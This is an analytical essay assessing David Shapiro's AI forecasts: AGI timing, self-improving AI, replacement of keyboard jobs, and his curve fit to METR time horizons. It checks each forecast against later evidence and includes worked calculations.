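Shapiro never argued that AI would turn out well by itself. Besides the race and bioweapons, he worries about who will own the machines. In August 2025 he wrote that the real risk was concentrated capital, citing Nvidia's share of more than 90% of the market for data-centre chips. In January 2026 he called techno-feudalism the default outcome, meaning a society in which a few owners of automated capital charge everyone else for access and ordinary people have lost their bargaining power. By May he was writing that most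 people risked becoming "redundant biomass", though he did argue that elites would gain nothing by eliminating everyone else while they all share one planet.

These essays weaken his case for speed more than the safety researchers' arguments do. He blames techno-feudalism partly on the rivalry with China and the vast build-out of data centres, yet in 2024 and 2025 he was urging America to race harder. The essays also weaken his theory of domestication, because consumers can shape AI only while they have money to spend, and he predicts in his post-labor economics that automation will take away most people's wages.

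## The critics' case and the record of his forecasts

Few named writers have criticised Shapiro's forecasts at length. The clearest complaint comes from Brian Wang, who runs the technology blog NextBigFuture. In July 2024, two months before Shapiro's AGI date, Wang wrote that Shapiro had hyped 2024, had then overcorrected, and had never been precise. Wang also forecasts early AGI, so he was not objecting to short timelines as such.

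Tree, a pseudonymous blogger, mentions Shapiro only in passing, in an essay reposted on NewsBlur as *Build AI or Be Buried By Those Who Do*. Tree sorts people into evangelists, skeptics and doomers, and puts Shapiro's "simultaneously hopeful-but-terrifying" videos with the evangelists. Tree doesn't test any of Shapiro's forecasts, because the essay's main argument is that the American right should build its own AI whichever group is correct. The essay is therefore useful only as evidence of Shapiro's reputation.

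Critics say that Shapiro missed a predicted date, changes what his words mean, is too confident, and writes titles for attention. He did miss his September 2024 date on any strict definition of AGI. Overcorrecting is common, though. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, describes how short timelines spread through the AI world in early 2025 and how forecasts lengthened later that year, to longer waits than before. Shapiro published his most aggressive projection while other forecasts were lengthening.

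The charge about definitions applies to "fast takeoff" as well as AGI. In *AI Slow vs. Fast Takeoff, Defined*, from 17 September 2025, Shapiro explains that the term originally meant a jump from human-level to vastly superhuman intelligence, perhaps within days or hours. He then says he believes in a fast takeoff, by which he means a few years of rapid progress and a couple more while businesses absorb it. He acknowledges the change and calls the term useless, but readers who know the older meaning will think his forecast is much more dramatic than it is.

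Overconfidence is harder to measure because Shapiro rarely attaches a probability to a date. If a forecaster gives fifty events a 60% chance each, readers can later check whether about thirty of them happened, but they can't do that with a word like "imminent". Although Shapiro calculated the odds of human catastrophe to two decimal places, he gives no odds for most claims that readers could check within a year or two.

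The charge about titles is the easiest to support. Video Highlight lists "Why Every Phone Will Have AGI by 2026", "9 Things That AI and Robotics Will Destroy Forever!" and "The Last 7 Years of Human Work", all from a three-week period in early 2025.

### Phones, coders and self-improving AI

Shapiro's forecast of 29 January 2025 about AGI on phones failed. Twenty months later, the economist Basil Halperin still said that even the best models were not AGI, and phones can only run much smaller ones. If a phone "has" AGI whenever its owner can open a chatbot, the forecast was already true by Shapiro's own account when he made it, since he had said two months earlier that AGI had arrived. Three days after the video, according to Video Highlight, he made a much weaker claim, that AGI would soon run on common devices such as phones and home computers.

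The obstacle was partly physical, because a model has to fit in a device's memory. A year later, in *Why AI is slowing down in 2026*, Shapiro described manufacturers moving memory production from consumer electronics to AI data centres, while the phone maker Xiaomi warned of higher prices.

His April 2025 prediction of superhuman coders by the end of that year came closer. According to Personal Learnings, he reported in January 2026 that AI was writing nearly 100% of the code at frontier laboratories. If "superhuman" means producing code faster than any person, models had managed that before he made the forecast. If it means doing a programmer's whole job better than the best programmers, they were well short. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* puts METR's time horizon at nearly five hours in late 2025, which means the best model failed about half the tasks that take a skilled person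 that long.

The *AI 2027* team didn't think coding was close to full automation either. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, published in December 2025, put that milestone about three to five years later than the team's previous model had. Daniel Kokotajlo's own median was late 2029, and about three months after the model's publication, the AI Futures Project reported that he had moved it earlier.

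On 23 January 2026, Shapiro published "Recursive Self Improvement is SIX MONTHS away!" Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster. The six months ended on 23 July. Seven weeks earlier, Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported the company's warning that the process might come sooner than expected. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic defines the end point as a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and writes, "We are not there yet".

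On that definition, there is no sign that Shapiro's forecast came true. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the systems used in AI research as assistants, with human programmers in charge. But in *Anthropic thinks "FOOM" is near*, an essay on the events of mid-2026, Shapiro uses a looser definition, in which AI systems can "meaningfully contribute or even take over" their own training and enhancement. If contributing is enough, self-improvement had already been happening for years when he predicted it was six months away, because he said in February 2025 that researchers had been using GPT models to speed up their work since GPT-4.

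The best evidence in his favour lies between those two definitions. METR (2026), in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Doubling the pace is a large effect, and it appeared within a year of Shapiro's article. He was right that the feedback was about to matter, although if he meant that people would soon play no part in it, he was wrong.

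He had allowed more time in February 2025, when he said that people might be out of model research altogether within one to three years, a forecast that stays open until February 2028. The term "recursive self-improvement" may be coming to be used as loosely as "AGI". Willison (2026) wrote, "I think it's their new AGI," after noticing that OpenAI used the abbreviation RSI without explaining it.

### Jobs done at a keyboard

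In April 2025 Shapiro predicted that between 2025 and 2030 AI would fully replace "KVM jobs", his term for jobs done entirely with a keyboard, video screen and mouse. He expected robots to replace most other labour between 2040 and 2060. It is too early to judge that forecast.

The keyboard forecast has four years left, but he also described its shape. According to Personal Learnings, he expected the jobs to go along an S-curve of about seven years, with a slow start, a steep middle and a slow finish. The usual formula for such a curve is

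share replaced = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where *m* is the midpoint and *k* sets the steepness. Suppose that 1% of these jobs had gone by late April 2025 and that 99% will have gone by the end of 2030. The curve then puts the loss at about 12% by early December 2026. If it takes seven full years from April 2025, the loss so far should be about 8%, but the curve runs into 2032 and misses his deadline. To take seven years and still finish on time it must have started at the end of 2023, and then about a third of the jobs should be gone already.

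Employment hasn't fallen that far even in one of the most exposed occupations. Revelio Labs (2026), a workforce data firm, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that call center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline coincided with the rise of chatbots, but they may not have caused all of it. The decline is not very far behind the gentlest of the three curves, so the forecast could still come true, but the steep part would have to start very soon.

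Shapiro's estimates of job losses have come down. In August 2025 he calculated that AI and automation had absorbed 300,000 to 500,000 American jobs in the first seven months of that year. In February 2026 he estimated that AI had displaced or prevented the creation of 200,000 to 300,000 jobs in all of 2025. The later estimate is probably better because it covers AI alone and he reached similar figures by two methods. If 30 million Americans hold keyboard jobs, the later estimate equals at most 1% of those jobs.

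The models also can't yet do most of this work unaided. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026) cites findings that AI still fails at more than 95% of remote freelance projects, which are almost by definition keyboard work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six newer models on tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard, which is a lot of useful work, but someone at Epoch would still have to find and fix the rest. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

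Other people in the industry have become more cautious too. The AI Daily Brief reports that Sam Altman no longer expects a jobs apocalypse and admits that his intuitions about entry-level office work were off. Shapiro's 2026 writing is also more cautious. He has often explained that legal departments at large American companies can delay a chatbot, and in February he predicted that these companies would need at least 18 months, until August 2027, to adopt AI agents. That leaves a little over three years for every keyboard job to disappear.

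### 850 hours by mid-2027

Shapiro's most precise forecast is also one of his most extreme. In September 2025 he projected that by mid-2027 models would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person more than 850 hours, or about five months of full-time work. For mid-2028 he projected nearly 60,000 hours, or about thirty years.

He got these numbers by fitting a curve to METR's time horizons. According to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a summary of METR's paper, the horizon had been doubling every seven months and might recently have sped up. With *h* for the horizon in hours and *t* for time in months, steady doubling gives a straight line:

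log₂ h = a + bt

Here *b* is the number of doublings per month, so a seven-month doubling time means b = 1/7. Shapiro used a curve that bends upwards:

log₂ h = a + bt + ct², with c > 0

The number of doublings per month is now b + 2ct. It grows with time, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

When Shapiro published the projection, METR's time horizon for GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Reaching 850 hours in the 21.5 months he allowed would require an increase of about 372 times, or 8.5 doublings, at an average of 2.5 months each. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach just 19 hours by the same date. Going from 850 to 60,000 hours would then take another 6.1 doublings in one year.

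A curve of this form through METR's starting value and Shapiro's two projected points gives the following:

| Date | Horizon on the curve | Doubling time at that date |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 2.3 hours | 3.1 months |
| End of 2025 | about 5 hours | 2.9 months |
| Mid-March 2026 | about 10 hours | 2.7 months |
| Early December 2026 | about 100 hours | 2.4 months |
| Mid-2027 | 850 hours | 2.1 months |
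| Mid-2028 | 60,000 hours | 1.8 months |

The measurements from the first six months kept up with the curve. Zero Shot Press gives nearly five hours for late 2025, which is about what the curve predicts. Self Aligned's newsletter issue *I broke up with Substack* puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours early in 2026, slightly ahead of the curve. Growth from 2.3 to 12 hours in six months is 2.4 doublings, or one every 2.5 months, which is the average pace Shapiro needed.

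Better-known forecasters have moved towards Shapiro's projection, which looked extreme in September 2025. According to the same newsletter, Ajeya Cotra predicted in January 2026 that the horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and by spring she had raised that to more than 100 hours. Shapiro's curve gives about 130 hours for the same date.

That doesn't show that the curve bends. Six months of data can't distinguish an accelerating curve from a straight line that is steeper than the old one. With a constant doubling time of 2.5 months, the horizon would still reach 850 hours in mid-2027, but a year later it would be about 24,000 hours instead of 60,000. If the bend continues, the curve passes an absurd eight million hours by mid-2029, more than 4,000 years of full-time work. Shapiro had made a similar fit with GPT-5 Pro's help in August 2025, and Personal Learnings notes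 that the models' own responses described the extrapolation as physically implausible.

He also argued that METR's data understates AI's abilities because it measures raw models rather than agents. That seems mistaken, since emptysqua.re's summary defines the time horizon by what an AI agent can complete.

Even if the 850-hour forecast is correct, it would mean less for jobs than it appears to. The forecast is for a 50% success rate, which is too low for most employers, and at 80% the best horizon METR had published by May 2026 was only about three hours. METR's tasks are also software tasks, which is one reason a model can have a horizon of many hours and still fail at most freelance projects. An 850-hour horizon would also be hard to measure directly, because METR would need many tasks that each take a person about five months.

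### The sober articles of January 2026

Shapiro writes some hype, but on 20 January 2026, three days before the article on self-improvement, he published a long check of claims about AI and mathematics. According to Personal Learnings, he pointed out that AI had solved none of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, and that some supposed solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős were answers the models had found in existing papers. He also credited AI with computer-checked proofs and with scores on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems, that had risen from 2% to 40% in 14 months.

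He was describing AI as it was then, not predicting that it would stay the same. A score's rise from 2% to 40% in 14 months suggests that such descriptions can quickly go out of date, so a sober article is not necessarily a better guide to the next year than an excited one.

On 29 January, six days after the self-improvement article, he published the one on the slowdown. He wrote that large new data centres in America were waiting five to seven years for a grid connection, and that big transformers took about two and a half years to arrive. The high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need was sold out through 2026. Many insurers refused to cover any harm involving AI, so some companies wouldn't use it at all. He expected a "digestion phase" until about 2028.

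The two articles' forecasts are compatible if they are about different things. In *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, technologik usefully distinguishes faster improvement in models from faster change in the economy, which also depends on deployment and adoption. Shapiro made roughly the same distinction, writing that the research frontier "continues advancing at pace" and that science was not the bottleneck. Laboratories could therefore speed up while hospitals and banks waited for electricity and insurance. The title of his article, "Why AI is slowing down in 2026", is as misleading as some of his excited ones, because the article is mostly about how slowly companies can build and use AI.

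The explanations are much harder to reconcile. In the self-improvement article, according to Personal Learnings, Shapiro argued that the physical limits on computing power, energy and data were disappearing, and that people and institutions now set the pace through permits, governance, trust and alignment. Six days later he called power, grid connections and memory "hard physical limits", and said that safety debates and federal regulation hardly slowed anything. Both accounts mention grid permits, but he otherwise nearly reversed the order of importance.

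The difference also matters for self-improvement, because an AI researcher still needs chips to test its ideas. If power and memory are scarce, a laboratory can speed up its research only by using its chips more efficiently or diverting some from customers. METR's finding suggests that Anthropic did speed up during the year of supposed digestion despite these limits, though they may have reduced the gain.
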